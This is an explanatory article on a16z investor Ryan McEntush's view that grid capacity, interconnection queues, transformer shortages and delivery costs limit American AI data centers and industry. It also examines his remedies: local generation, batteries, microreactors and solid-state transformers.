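# Ryan McEntush on electricity and the power grid as a limit on American AI

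## What McEntush claims, and how a data center gets its power

Ryan McEntush, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that the United States needs far more electricity than its grid can readily deliver, and that artificial intelligence is one of several reasons why. He made the claim most fully in *Decentralizing the Electric Grid* (April 2024), which cited an expectation that demand would nearly double by 2040. It attributed this to "factors like AI compute, reshoring, and 'electrification'", meaning the computers that train and run AI models, the return of factories from abroad, and the switch of cars, heating and industrial processes from fuel to electricity. He wrote that the grid was struggling to keep pace. He did not rank the three causes or give AI a share of the growth, and he does not estimate there or in his later essays how far a shortage of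 power slows AI down. His subject is the country's physical infrastructure, with AI as a large new customer. His claim is weaker than that of *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), an article in the magazine Works in Progress, which starts from the premise that energy is the bottleneck of the AI buildout.

McEntush is an investing partner on a16z's American Dynamism team. According to a16z's *America is Building again*, the team backs companies that serve the national interest, in fields such as defense, aerospace and manufacturing. He has an economics degree and worked at a cybersecurity company before he became an investor. His author page, a16z's *Ryan McEntush*, lists subjects ranging from industrial policy and maritime history to lunar colonization. His firm owns stakes in some of the energy companies he praises.

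### From the power plant to the server

The generators in a power plant produce electricity at thousands or tens of thousands of volts, which is too low to send it far efficiently. The power a line carries is its voltage times its current (P = V × I), but the power it loses as heat grows with the square of the current (I² × R, where R is the resistance of the wire). Sending the same power through the same line at ten times the voltage therefore takes a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much heat. So a transformer, a device that raises or lowers voltage, steps it up beside the plant, often to several hundred thousand volts, and transmission lines carry the power across the region. Near the users, substations step the voltage down and feed distribution lines, the local network on poles and under streets. Another transformer then lowers it to a level that a house or shop can use.

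The standard transformer is simple, with two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetism drives a current in the second. The ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of their voltages. McEntush and Erin Price-Wright, a general partner at a16z, think this simplicity has become a handicap. In *Investing in Heron Power* (Price-Wright and McEntush, 2026), they complain that the device has barely changed in half a century and that software can neither monitor nor control it. More immediately, they say, every link in the grid needs transformers, and a developer with new capacity to connect waits years for one.

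A data center campus that draws hundreds of megawatts would overwhelm ordinary distribution lines, so the utility usually connects it to the transmission network through a dedicated substation with large transformers. Equipment on the campus then lowers the voltage in steps, to roughly one volt at the chips. Along the way, the current passes through switchgear and past batteries that can supply power in an outage until backup generators start. Power supplies near the servers convert it from alternating to direct current.

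None of this equipment stores much energy, so grid operators have to keep generation equal to load, the electricity that users draw at a given moment. They track the balance by the frequency of the alternating current, which they hold at 60 hertz in the United States. If generation falls short, the frequency drops, and McEntush warns that a large enough deviation can damage equipment or black out a region. Operators therefore study a proposed power plant or storage project before connecting it. The project waits in the interconnection queue while the operator works out whether the grid at that spot can take the extra power and what upgrades that would require. Data centers normally go through a different study, as users, so the queue McEntush writes about delays them only indirectly, by holding up the plants that would supply them.

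People often confuse capacity with energy. Capacity is the most power that a plant or a grid can supply at once, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Energy is what it delivers over time, in megawatt-hours (MWh). Take a campus that draws 1 GW and runs at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 8,760,000 MWh

The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, reports that American data centers used 176 million MWh in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's electricity. The campus would add about 5% to that total. (A real campus would use somewhat less, since its servers seldom all run at full power.) A 1 GW reactor matches the campus's load on paper but would not quite cover its use over a year. McEntush (2023) writes in *How to Scale Nuclear Power* that American reactors produce a little over 90% of what they would if they ran at full power without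 stopping. At 90%, the reactor would produce about 7.9 million MWh a year, almost 900,000 MWh less than the campus would use at full load. The campus would also need another source whenever the reactor was down.

The distinction also affects bills, because utilities size lines and transformers for the peak. A user who drew 1 GW for only one hour a day would need much the same equipment as the campus but buy one twenty-fourth of the energy, so each megawatt-hour would have to cover far more of the cost of the wires and transformers. McEntush separates this delivery cost from the cost of generating the power, and argues that delivery costs have risen by much more than generation costs have fallen. He blames this partly on increasingly volatile load. A data center that runs day and night spreads the delivery cost over more energy. Whether it raises its neighbors' bills still depends on who pays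 for the new lines and transformers, and on whether there is enough generation.

A data center can also skip much of the chain by making its own electricity. Behind-the-meter power is generation or storage on the user's own site, on the user's side of the utility meter, such as gas engines and turbines, fuel cells, solar panels and batteries. SemiAnalysis forecasts in *US Grid Constraints Towards 40GW*, a 2026 industry analysis, that such sources will power well over half of new American data-center load. McEntush uses the term more broadly. His 2024 list of behind-the-meter technology includes home batteries and microreactors (nuclear reactors small enough for a truck to carry), but also heat pumps, smart thermostats and car chargers, which use electricity rather than make it. He groups them together because he proposes a decentralized grid, in which many local sources, batteries and controllable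 appliances surround the old network of big plants and one-way lines. He would keep that central grid, which he wrote "also needs to grow in size".

### The argument from 2023 to 2026

McEntush barely discusses AI in his October 2023 essay on nuclear power. He argues that the United States should mass-produce reactors, on the scale of hundreds of gigawatts, and blames the long halt in construction more on project management, financing and policy than on engineering. Near the end, he includes data centers with factories and industrial parks as customers that will pay extra for a steady supply. He mentions the training of AI models in passing, as one of several trends that make such customers more important.

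By the following February, AI had become more prominent. *Fraying Wires* (McEntush and Smith, 2024), a podcast on the grid, covered outages, storage, gas and nuclear power, and a16z's short description of the episode lists the surging demands of AI first among the pressures on the grid. The April essay grew out of the same material. It puts "AI compute" first among its three causes of rising demand, but nearly all of its argument would hold without AI. Most of the essay is about solar and wind farms whose output comes and goes, heat pumps that push up the winter peak, and rooftop panels that send power backwards through a network built for one direction. McEntush returns to AI's power supply only near the end, where he gives the nuclear-powered data centers that Amazon and Microsoft were pursuing as the extreme case of customers who generate their own power.

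In 2025 McEntush began to cover the industries that supply the grid as well as the grid itself. *It's Time to Mine* (McEntush and Price-Wright, 2025), from May, is about critical minerals. *America's Energy Problem* (Ulevitch, Price-Wright and McEntush, 2025), a July podcast with a third a16z investor, David Ulevitch, returns to electricity. In its summary, the firm blames AI, electric vehicles, manufacturing and data centers for demand that the grid cannot meet. Because the summary covers a conversation among several people, its wording is not evidence of what McEntush in particular believes.

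McEntush's strongest sentence about AI dates from August 2025. In *The Electro-Industrial Stack Will Move the World*, McEntush (2025) imagines American companies without a domestic base of suppliers. Ten named firms could not field drones, land rockets or deliver batteries, and "frontier AI labs can't train or serve models". He is describing the lack of a whole supply chain, including chips, though out of context the quotation reads like a claim that AI will run out of power. He writes that these technologies will need far more generation, but that this is not the focus of the essay.

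McEntush uses the term "electro-industrial stack" for the linked technologies that let software control physical machines, and he divides it into five layers. The bottom layer is minerals and metals, where he thinks refining, which China dominates, gives more leverage than the ore itself. Batteries store energy and release it on demand. Power electronics, which are semiconductor switches increasingly made from silicon carbide or gallium nitride, convert and regulate electricity between a source and whatever uses it. Motors and actuators turn electricity into movement. The top layer, compute, consists of processors and the memory, packaging and software around them. McEntush insists that the five layers form one system, because a country that fixes only one moves the bottleneck to the next.

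Electricity supply enters this stack mainly in the third layer, power electronics. McEntush puts the grid's transformers there because he wants to replace the steel-and-oil kind with solid-state transformers, which control voltage and power flow with semiconductor switches run by software. The same layer includes the equipment that feeds the servers. He mentions new data-center designs that distribute direct current at 800 volts, and Innoscience, a Chinese company that is now one of Nvidia's suppliers of chips for such systems. Batteries are also part of electricity supply, because they can power a site when the grid is short. The essay comes closest to linking power with the AI race in an aside under compute. McEntush writes that American export controls limit China's access to the best processors, yet Chinese computing clusters keep growing on older chips, powered in part by an electric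 grid twice the size of America's. He does not develop the thought, which implies that plentiful power can partly make up for worse chips. To support that, he would need to show how much more electricity the older chips use for the same work.

Later versions of the idea are looser. In a16z's *Big Ideas 2026*, a collection of short predictions by the firm's investors, McEntush lists data centers among the things the stack powers, along with electric vehicles, drones and modern manufacturing. McEntush (2026), in the January essay *Everything is Computer*, argues that the United States designs finished products well and can mostly obtain the basic components, but lacks the firms that turn cheap components into working modules, such as switches into heat-tolerant inverters and cells into safe battery packs. He calls this gap the "missing middle". His summary of the stack now includes sensors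 but no longer includes minerals. The essay is about electronics manufacturing, and it bears on AI's electricity only to the extent that the grid and data centers need the same kinds of modules.

The February 2026 article with Price-Wright brings together the grid and the hardware. It announces that a16z has invested in Heron Power, a start-up that makes solid-state transformers, and opens with public anger over electricity prices. Price-Wright and McEntush say that people at town halls expect AI companies to build new private power systems while everyone else makes do with the aging grid. They write that a rich country should not have to choose between winning the AI race and sparing its citizens higher bills. In the same month, President Trump announced that Meta, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies had pledged to carry more of the energy and grid costs of their data centers.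 The Belfer Center notes that the pledge is voluntary. It would shift the cost of new equipment onto the companies that cause it, whereas Price-Wright and McEntush hope that better equipment will lower the cost for everyone. They give no figures for what their approach would save a household, or by when, so it remains unclear whether the country can avoid the trade-off.

It is also slightly at odds with what McEntush wrote two years earlier, in 2024, when he expected heavy users to generate more and more of their own power and welcomed the change. But he also saw a danger that wealthy customers might leave the grid altogether. Fewer people would then have to pay for the same wires, and more of them would want to leave. The town-hall fear is of the same spiral, with AI companies in place of the wealthy customers. His two positions are compatible if data centers that generate their own power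 stay connected and keep paying for the shared network, but he has not spelled out that condition.

As of August 2026, none of the titles added to his author page since then concerned the civilian grid. The latest, a16z's *Keeping the Drone Swarm Alive*, which he wrote with John Aguillard, is about fuel and maintenance for military drones. His firm has continued to discuss electricity without him. In a16z's May 2026 podcast *How Radiant and Heron Are Rethinking Power Generation and Delivery*, Price-Wright and her colleague Erik Torenberg discussed with the founders of two energy start-ups why delivery, and not generation, is the real bottleneck. McEntush does not go that far in his essays. He complains more about delivery than about generation, but he calls for much more of both.

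## Why new power arrives slowly: his figures and the bottlenecks behind them

McEntush's case starts with demand. A full doubling of electricity demand between 2024, when he wrote, and 2040 would mean growth of about 4.4% a year. By contrast, Pat Wood, a former chair of the federal energy regulator, recalls that demand was basically flat from the late 1990s until the pandemic, in The Pew Charitable Trusts' podcast episode *Keeping the Lights on in the Age of AI* (2025). The economy grew in those years, but more efficient buildings and light bulbs kept its electricity use flat. Wood adds that the people who run the industry have never worked in it while it was growing.

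AI could cause most of the growth in electricity use over the next few years and still account for only a minority of a doubling by 2040. The Belfer Center estimates that data centers used 176 million MWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the total, so the country used about 4 billion MWh. A doubling would add another 4 billion. To account for all of it, data centers would have to use nearly 24 times as much as they did in 2023. If their use grew fivefold, they would add about 700 million MWh, less than a fifth of the increase, and not all of them run AI. The rest would have to come from cars, heating, factories and other users.

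In some regions, near-term growth in electricity demand is more concentrated. In *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026), PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, describes data centers and other large loads as the only major source of growth. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, projects that data centers could use 33% of the electricity in commercial buildings by 2050, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. That category excludes homes and heavy industry.

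Forecasts of this kind are shaky, as Texas shows. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026) reports that recent forecasts imply the state must more than quadruple its energy production within six years. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid operator that produces those forecasts, says they are wrong because of the influx of data centers. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that large users had asked for 438 GW by June 2026, almost 90% of it for data centers. By early August the estimate was 474 GW, about 40% of the capacity of all U.S. power plants. A request costs far less than a data center, and a developer can make several for one project. McEntush's near-doubling is plausible, but the growth in requests is weak evidence for it.

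### The queue for power plants

In 2024 McEntush wrote that more than 2,000 GW of projects were waiting to connect to the grid, over 700 GW of which had joined the queue in 2022 alone. The country had 1,200 GW of installed capacity. His source was probably the count for the end of 2022 in *Queued Up* by Rand, Strauss and Gorman (2024), an annual report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. By the end of 2023 the queue had reached about 2,600 GW, as Utility Dive reported. It had shrunk to 2,061 GW by the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's July 2026 edition, so his figure is roughly right again.

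His other two figures also hold up. He wrote that only 10–20% of projects in the queue had historically been built, often more than five years after they applied. The July 2026 edition found that 13% of the capacity proposed between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. In the regions that have data, the typical project still takes more than five years to go from application to operation. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing a connection agreement.

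At McEntush's completion rates, 2,000 GW of applications would become 200 to 400 GW of plants and batteries. If all 400 GW were nuclear reactors running 90% of the time, they would produce about 3.2 billion MWh a year, short of the 4 billion that a doubling would add. A solar farm typically produces about a quarter of what it would at constant full power, so 400 GW of solar would supply only about 0.9 billion MWh. Batteries supply no net energy. At the end of 2025 the queue held 773 GW of solar, 749 GW of storage, 253 GW of gas and 220 GW of wind. The gas figure had risen 86% in a year, while the other three had fallen.

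This sum is not a forecast, because developers refill the queue every year. Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks the applications and supplies data to the Berkeley count, shows the turnover in 2025:

2,273 GW at the start + 481 GW of new applications − 733 GW withdrawn − 50 GW completed = 1,971 GW at the end

Completions may be speeding up. OK Energy Today's *U.S. Power Grid to Add Record 86 GW of Capacity in 2026* (2026) reports developers' plans, which include only 6.3 GW of gas. If the country added 86 GW a year from 2027 to 2040, it would add about 1,200 GW in total, as much capacity as it had when McEntush wrote. But the electricity it generates would not come close to doubling unless far more of the new capacity could run around the clock, and some old plants will close in the meantime.

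Speculative applications lengthen the wait for everyone. A developer cannot tell what a connection will cost until the grid operator has studied it, so many apply at several places and keep the cheapest. For each study, the operator has to assume which other projects will exist. If three solar farms are to share the cost of a new substation and one drops out, the operator must redo its calculations, and the remaining two may face a bill that drives them out as well. Studies and agreements took 33 months on average in 2010 and 56 months in 2023, according to PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from 'inefficient' US grid queues*.

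McEntush pointed to a reform that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, was already pushing. Under "first ready, first served", a developer must put down money and show progress, such as control of the land, to keep a place in the queue. The queue in PJM's region fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), but PJM had also closed it to new requests while it cleared the backlog. When it reopened, 715 projects totaling more than 200 GW qualified for the first round of studies.

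The queue for connecting to the grid has become shorter, and four grid operators, including those of California and Texas, signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025, which is a good sign. But Advanced Energy United, an industry group, had found no evidence by June 2026 that operators were processing requests faster, Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*.

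McEntush was more enthusiastic about Texas's method, "connect and manage". Elsewhere, an operator usually checks whether the wider network could carry a new plant's output under strain, and the developer may have to wait for upgrades far from the site. Texas concentrates on the local equipment the plant needs to connect safely, which shortens the wait. When lines farther away reach capacity, ERCOT orders the plant to cut its output and the owner loses the sales, so the plant's income is uncertain.

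A bill summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee credits this approach with roughly 43 GW of new generation in Texas between 2020 and 2024, while PJM, whose grid is twice as big, added 18 GW. It also says Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country. But the summary argues for a bill that would spread the method, and its comparison cannot separate the effect of the connection rules from that of the state's other advantages. McEntush himself mentions geography and market design, and Texas is also outside the federal connection procedures.

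### Rules for connecting data centers

Data centers apply as loads, in a separate queue from power plants, and Texas has been slow to handle their requests. In June 2026 it approved its first process for judging large requests together, and called the first group Batch Zero. Within weeks Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data center in the queue, and ERCOT delayed the review, as Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. McEntush had written that Texas would be the place to watch. The state has connected power plants quickly but struggled to decide which customers to connect.

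In the rest of the country, the rules are unsettled. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked FERC to speed up connections for users of 20 MW or more. According to the law firm White & Case, the department asserted that FERC has authority over large loads that connect directly to the interstate transmission system. That claim is sensitive because states regulate retail electricity sales and decide where power plants may go.

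On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones, rather than issuing a national rule. The orders themselves did not change any operator's rules. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested a threshold of 50 MW of peak load at a single site. It asked the operators for faster studies, clear costs, and arrangements for users that bring their own generation or can limit their draw. According to its fact sheet, FERC left the states to set retail rates and prevent cost shifts among retail customers.

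PJM's experience shows how hard it is to write new rules. It had proposed to curtail large loads that did not come with matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of that plan on the grounds that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM filed another plan, under which it would study new generation and new load together in one year instead of the two it now projects. A joint study can account for the power that a plant supplies to a data center next to it, which may reduce the upgrades that either requires. A data center willing to limit its use could also receive interim service while PJM's utilities finish the upgrades.

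PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the plan would slow connections for both power plants and customers. Miller works for an association of corporate energy buyers, whose members want those connections.

Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, reports that five operators had submitted reforms by November 19. These were proposals as of early December. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, is further along because FERC had already approved its faster study process for large loads. FERC has kept its national proceeding open, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, so it could still impose a common rule. A common rule would matter for the parts of the country without a regional operator,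 which the June orders do not cover.

### Transmission lines

Faster studies help only if there are transmission lines to carry the power. McEntush took his transmission figures from a Department of Energy report. He wrote that transmission must increase by 128% within regions and 412% between them to meet high load growth by 2035. He contrasted these figures with "far more optimistic projections" of 64% and 34%, respectively.

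The range of the estimates matters more than any single number. For links between regions, the high estimate is twelve times the low one. The estimates depend on how much load grows and where the new plants are built. A wind farm on the plains needs a much longer line to a distant city than a gas plant just outside it. Links between regions also let one region supply another during a storm or a windless week, so their value depends on how much backup each region has of its own. The 412% is therefore what the country would need in one demanding scenario. McEntush does not quote it as the amount that AI requires, which would be a mistake.

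Even the low estimates look difficult to meet at the recent pace of construction. A specialist on The Pew Charitable Trusts' podcast says American companies built 4,300 miles of high-voltage line in 2013 and only 55 miles in 2023. He says a new line takes around ten years, so a developer who started in 2026 would finish around 2036, about a year after the date in McEntush's figures. McEntush partly blames regulation and wants to streamline reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve.

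Utilities can get more out of the lines they have. Without sensors to track a line's real condition, operators have to assume conditions that are worse than usual. The Pew specialist estimates that adding sensors lets them send 10 to 30% more power through the line. Replacing the wires on existing towers with better ones can add 50 to 110%. Either job takes between three months and three years. Pew campaigns for these technologies. They cannot link two regions that have no line between them, but the low estimate for growth within regions, 64%, is inside the range that new wires can add on a given route.

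### Transformers

McEntush's figures for transformers changed from essay to essay. In 2024 he reported waits of more than 12 months and a 400% price surge for large power transformers, the heavy units in substations. In August 2025 he wrote that "some unit prices are up 95%". Taken literally, the 2024 figure means prices rose fivefold, while the 2025 figure means some prices slightly less than doubled.

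Both figures show that transformers have become much more expensive, but readers cannot combine them into a trend or conclude from the second that prices fell. The 2024 figure is for large power transformers alone. The 2025 figure is for unspecified units, in a passage that covers both power transformers and the much smaller distribution transformers on poles and beside buildings. McEntush gives no starting year for either figure, and a rise looks bigger when measured from a year when prices were low. Manufacturers also build large units to order, so prices vary with size, voltage and the cost of copper and steel.

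The wait for transformers seems to have grown. In February 2026 Price-Wright and McEntush put it at "years", without saying how many. St. John, in *Heron Power raises $140M to modernize electrical transformers*, also describes conventional equipment as backlogged and increasingly expensive. Part of the problem is a shortage of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals let a transformer's core magnetize easily and waste little energy. Manufacturers need more of this steel to build more conventional transformers. Some of these claims come from people with a stake in solid-state transformers, which Heron Power and its investors at a16z offer as a way around the shortage.

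In 2025 McEntush added that the United States imports 80% of its power transformers and half of its distribution transformers. He wrote that demand for some classes of power transformer had tripled since 2020, and that more than half of the country's 40 million distribution transformers were past their 33-year service life. Transformers can keep working past that age, so utilities can spread out the replacements, but they will be buying for old neighborhoods and new customers at the same time.

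A large data center campus depends mainly on the scarce, custom-built transformers in its substation. The aging distribution transformers are mostly a problem for homes and shops. They affect data centers to the extent that the two kinds compete for the same steel and factory space.

### The cost of delivery

McEntush argues that these obstacles eventually raise the delivery costs on customers' bills, and he thinks this increase has outweighed the savings from cheap renewables and natural gas. He gives reasons, but no figures for either change.

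One cause is the way utilities earn money. Regulators generally allow them a fixed return on what they invest in equipment, an arrangement McEntush compares to defense contracts that pay a company's costs plus a profit. Another cause is rooftop solar. California used to let homeowners sell surplus power back at the full retail price, which includes the cost of the wires, even though they still used those wires. Utilities raised distribution charges to make up the lost revenue. The state has since cut the payment to roughly the wholesale price. McEntush also blames the long lines to remote wind and solar farms, which carry little power when there is little wind or sun.

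Weather damage also adds to utilities' costs, and would do so even if load stayed flat and nobody built another solar farm. In the Pew podcast, Jennifer Hiller, who covers energy for The Wall Street Journal, agrees that delivery makes up much of the bill and says that hurricanes and wildfires force utilities to replace or strengthen equipment. McEntush mentions that outages, mostly from weather, have reached a 20-year high, but he treats them as a source of demand for hardware.

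The other half of his claim, that generation keeps getting cheaper, has held up less well. In November 2026 PJM Inside Lines attributed rising electricity prices in its region to a continuing shortfall in new generation. McEntush's description of the wholesale market explains how prices can rise while solar panels and batteries get cheaper. Grid operators hold auctions in which the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all. When load grows faster than new plants can connect, operators must use more expensive plants more often, and every generator collects the higher price. Queue delays therefore raise the cost of the electricity itself as well as the cost of delivering it.

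## His remedies: local power, batteries, small reactors and new transformers

McEntush's main remedy is to put generation and storage close to the people who use the electricity. Power from a rooftop panel or a reactor beside a factory does not need a long transmission line, so nobody has to get permits for the line, pay for it or wait ten years for it. He expects software to coordinate these local sources with the central grid.

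He wants the central grid to grow as well, because a local source's output rarely matches its user's demand hour by hour. A house with solar panels may export power at noon and import it after dark. Over a year, the panels might supply half of the house's energy without lowering its peak demand on a winter evening, and the wires have to be big enough for that peak. McEntush concedes that decentralized grids do not automatically provide reliable power, and notes that some rural communities in India prefer a central supply.

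Local power is also hard to achieve for a large data center. McEntush writes that a solar farm produces 200 MWh per acre and a nuclear plant over 57,000. If those are annual figures, a 1 GW campus running at full load would need nearly 44,000 acres of solar panels, about 68 square miles, but only about 150 acres of nuclear plant. That helps explain why his argument about self-generation ends with reactors for the heaviest users.

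### Who pays for the wires

The main objection to self-generation is that it shifts fixed costs onto everyone else. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on wires and equipment and sells 20 million MWh. It has to charge $50 per MWh for delivery. If customers who buy a fifth of that energy start generating their own, the utility must recover the same $1 billion from 16 million MWh. The charge rises to $62.50, which gives more customers a reason to leave.

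This is the "death spiral" that McEntush warned of in 2024, and he reports that some people think one has begun in Hawaii. California's utilities proposed to recover more of their costs through fixed monthly charges that rose with income, so that a household could not avoid paying for the wires just by buying less energy. The state dropped that plan for a milder one. McEntush feared that this kind of charge would drive wealthy customers away.

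The objection is weaker for a new data center that never connects to the grid, because it has never paid for the shared network and its absence doesn't raise anyone's bill. But if a data center generates its own power and wants the grid as a backup, the utility has to hold capacity ready for it, and other customers will bear that cost unless the data center pays for it.

A data center that connects to the grid could lower its neighbors' bills. Suppose a campus buys 8 million MWh a year from the invented utility, which spends another $200 million a year on lines and transformers to serve it. If everyone pays the same rate, the delivery charge falls from $50 to about $43 per MWh. But households gain only if the campus raises the price of generation by less than the $7 they save on delivery. If the campus closes while the utility is still paying for the new equipment, the delivery charge for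 the remaining customers rises to $60.

The evidence that data centers raise bills is strongest in PJM's region. PJM says that large loads drive the growth in demand there and that new generation has not kept up. This suggests data centers have made electricity more expensive for households in the region, though it does not show by how much. The evidence that large users spread fixed costs is less direct. Delivery costs rose while demand was flat and utilities had few new sales to spread their spending over, but storm damage and other factors also raised them. A steady new user is most likely to lower other customers' bills where there is spare generation, and PJM has too little.

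### Batteries

Storage lets a utility build for something closer to the average load than to the peak. Imagine a neighborhood that draws 200 kilowatts (kW) for most of the day and 500 kW between 6 and 9 in the evening. Without storage, its transformer and wires have to carry 500 kW. Batteries that supply 200 kW for those three hours cut the peak on the wires to 300 kW, a reduction of 40%:

500 kW − 200 kW = 300 kW

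200 kW × 3 hours = 600 kWh of storage

The batteries can recharge overnight. Recharging them over 12 hours adds a little over 50 kW to the load, so it does not create a new peak. The method fails if the peak outlasts the batteries, as it might in a cold spell of several days.

McEntush's case study is Base Power, a Texas company that installs batteries at homes and businesses and controls them together as a "virtual power plant". He thinks its business model could work for the wider battery industry: earn money first from storage services and customer relationships, where margins are higher, and then move into making components. Price-Wright (2025), in *Investing in Base Power*, argues that the batteries also let grid operators avoid running expensive backup plants and postpone transmission upgrades needed only in rare emergencies. She predicts lower prices and fewer outages, but gives no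 measurements of either.

In August 2026, Base Power raised $1 billion at a valuation of $13 billion and launched a battery that it builds in Austin, according to Dina (2026) in *Base Power hits $13bn to turn homes into grid capacity*. The smaller version stores 39.2 kWh, so 16 of them would hold enough energy for the neighborhood above. Martucci (2026) reports in *Pay-as-you-go batteries* that leased batteries make most sense where the grid is congested and utilities have good programs for paying battery owners, though experts expect them to spread elsewhere.

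Home batteries can free up room on the grid for a data center, but it would take many of them. Covering a 1 GW campus through a four-hour shortage would require 4,000 MWh of storage, or about 102,000 of Base Power's smaller units.

Scaling up also means buying more battery cells, and Chinese companies dominate cell manufacturing. McEntush estimates that CATL supplies about 40% of the world's electric-vehicle batteries and BYD about 20%. He thinks the market's shift toward lithium-iron-phosphate cells, which contain no nickel, is increasing China's lead. He cites the collapse of Northvolt, a Swedish manufacturer, to show how hard it is to catch up, because a new company must master the chemistry and produce few defective cells while earning thin margins. Assembling batteries in Austin does not by itself end the dependence on imported cells.

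### Nuclear power

In 2023 McEntush put the cost of a new American nuclear plant at over $10,000 per kilowatt of capacity. The Department of Energy (DOE) estimated that this would have to fall to around $3,600 before nuclear power could expand significantly. For a 1 GW plant, that would be a drop from over $10 billion to around $3.6 billion.

The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are his example of what goes wrong. The first started up seven years late, and he put the cost of the pair at more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Construction began before the design was complete, and Westinghouse, the designer, misjudged how long prefabricated parts would take. He contrasts Vogtle with Palo Verde in Arizona, a plant of nearly 4 GW that took 12 years and cost around $12 billion in today's dollars, or about $3,000 per kilowatt. Americans have therefore built reactors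 at the price DOE wants, but Palo Verde's builders worked when the country had many reactors under construction, and the industry now has to recover that experience.

His solution is to build the same design again and again, and small reactors make that easier. If each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10%, going from $10,000 to $3,600 per kilowatt would take almost ten doublings, or more than 800 reactors. That many 1 GW reactors would have two-thirds as much capacity as the American grid had in 2024, while the same number of 1 MW reactors would add up to less than one large reactor. A factory could also finance its early units more easily, because each would cost far less than a large plant.

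However, a microreactor is likely to cost much more per kilowatt at first. McEntush acknowledges that large plants have strong economies of scale, and he gives no price for a microreactor's power. He expects the first buyers to be those with expensive alternatives, such as remote military bases where the full cost of diesel can reach hundreds of dollars a gallon.

By late 2026 several companies had moved from designing reactors to testing them. President Trump had set a goal of three test reactors reaching criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, under DOE authorization by July 4, 2026. Four did, according to World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor to start up at test bed 'in days'* (2026). World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026) describes the first, a zero-power test of Antares' Mark-0. Such a test produces almost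 no heat, so it checks the nuclear physics but not the cooling or electricity generation. Antares (2026) plans to produce electricity in 2027. Westinghouse completed zero-power testing for its eVinci microreactor in August, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality testing milestone for Westinghouse's eVinci reactor* (2026).

Radiant, whose helium coolant and coated fuel particles McEntush praised in 2023, is attempting a more demanding test. Its Kaleidos reactor fits in a shipping container and should produce 3 MW of heat, enough for about 1 MW of electricity. On December 7, 2026, World Nuclear News reported that Radiant had permission to start the reactor at Idaho National Laboratory and had loaded half of the fuel, but had not reached criticality. The company expected to reach a third of full heat output by the end of the year. It then plans to run Kaleidos at full power for at least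 150 hours without an operator intervening, which no microreactor has done, according to Joule Post's *DOE Clears Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos Microreactor for Startup at Idaho Lab* (2026).

A 1 GW campus would need 1,000 of these reactors running nonstop, or about 1,100 if they averaged 90% of full output over the year. Someone would have to license, guard and refuel them all. Microreactors look better suited to bases, mines and small data centers than to the largest AI campuses.

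Licensing reform has gone further for test reactors than for commercial plants. In 2023 McEntush said that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted operating data before it would approve a new design, but a company could not collect the data without running a reactor. He suggested testing at government laboratories under DOE, and in June 2025 the department set up a program for such tests. The NRC must still approve reactors for commercial use. It has been in pre-application talks with Radiant since 2022. McEntush also doubted that Part 53, a set of NRC rules for advanced reactors that was then in draft, would simplify the process. The DOE tests do not settle that question, but they should give the NRC better data.

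### Solid-state transformers

An ordinary transformer works at the frequency of the grid, 60 hertz. A solid-state transformer temporarily raises the frequency. In a typical design for a data center, semiconductor switches turn the incoming alternating current into direct current, and more switches then reverse that current thousands of times a second. The rapidly alternating current passes through a small transformer, which changes the voltage. Switches on the other side convert the output to direct current for the servers. A customer who needs alternating current at 60 hertz adds another set of switches to produce it.

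The standard transformer equation shows why the core can be small:

V = 4.44 f N B A

V is the voltage across a coil, f is the frequency, N is the number of turns, B is the peak magnetic flux density in the core and A is the core's cross-sectional area. (The factor 4.44 is for a smooth sine wave. For the square waves that switches can produce, it is 4.) Solving for the area gives:

A = V / (4.44 f N B)

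If the frequency rises from 60 to 6,000 hertz and nothing else changes, the core needs only a hundredth of the area. The magnetism has much less time to build up before the current reverses, so a thin core can carry it without saturating.

Heat limits the gain. Every reversal wastes some energy in the core, and at high frequencies the current crowds toward the surface of the copper, which raises its resistance. The switches lose energy too. *Liquid Cooling System for a High Power, Medium Frequency, and Medium Voltage* (2023), an engineering paper on this kind of converter, identifies the core and copper losses as the limit on raising the frequency. Designers can reduce the core losses by lowering B, but then they need a larger core. If they cut B to a fifth, the core in the example shrinks by a factor of 20 instead of 100.

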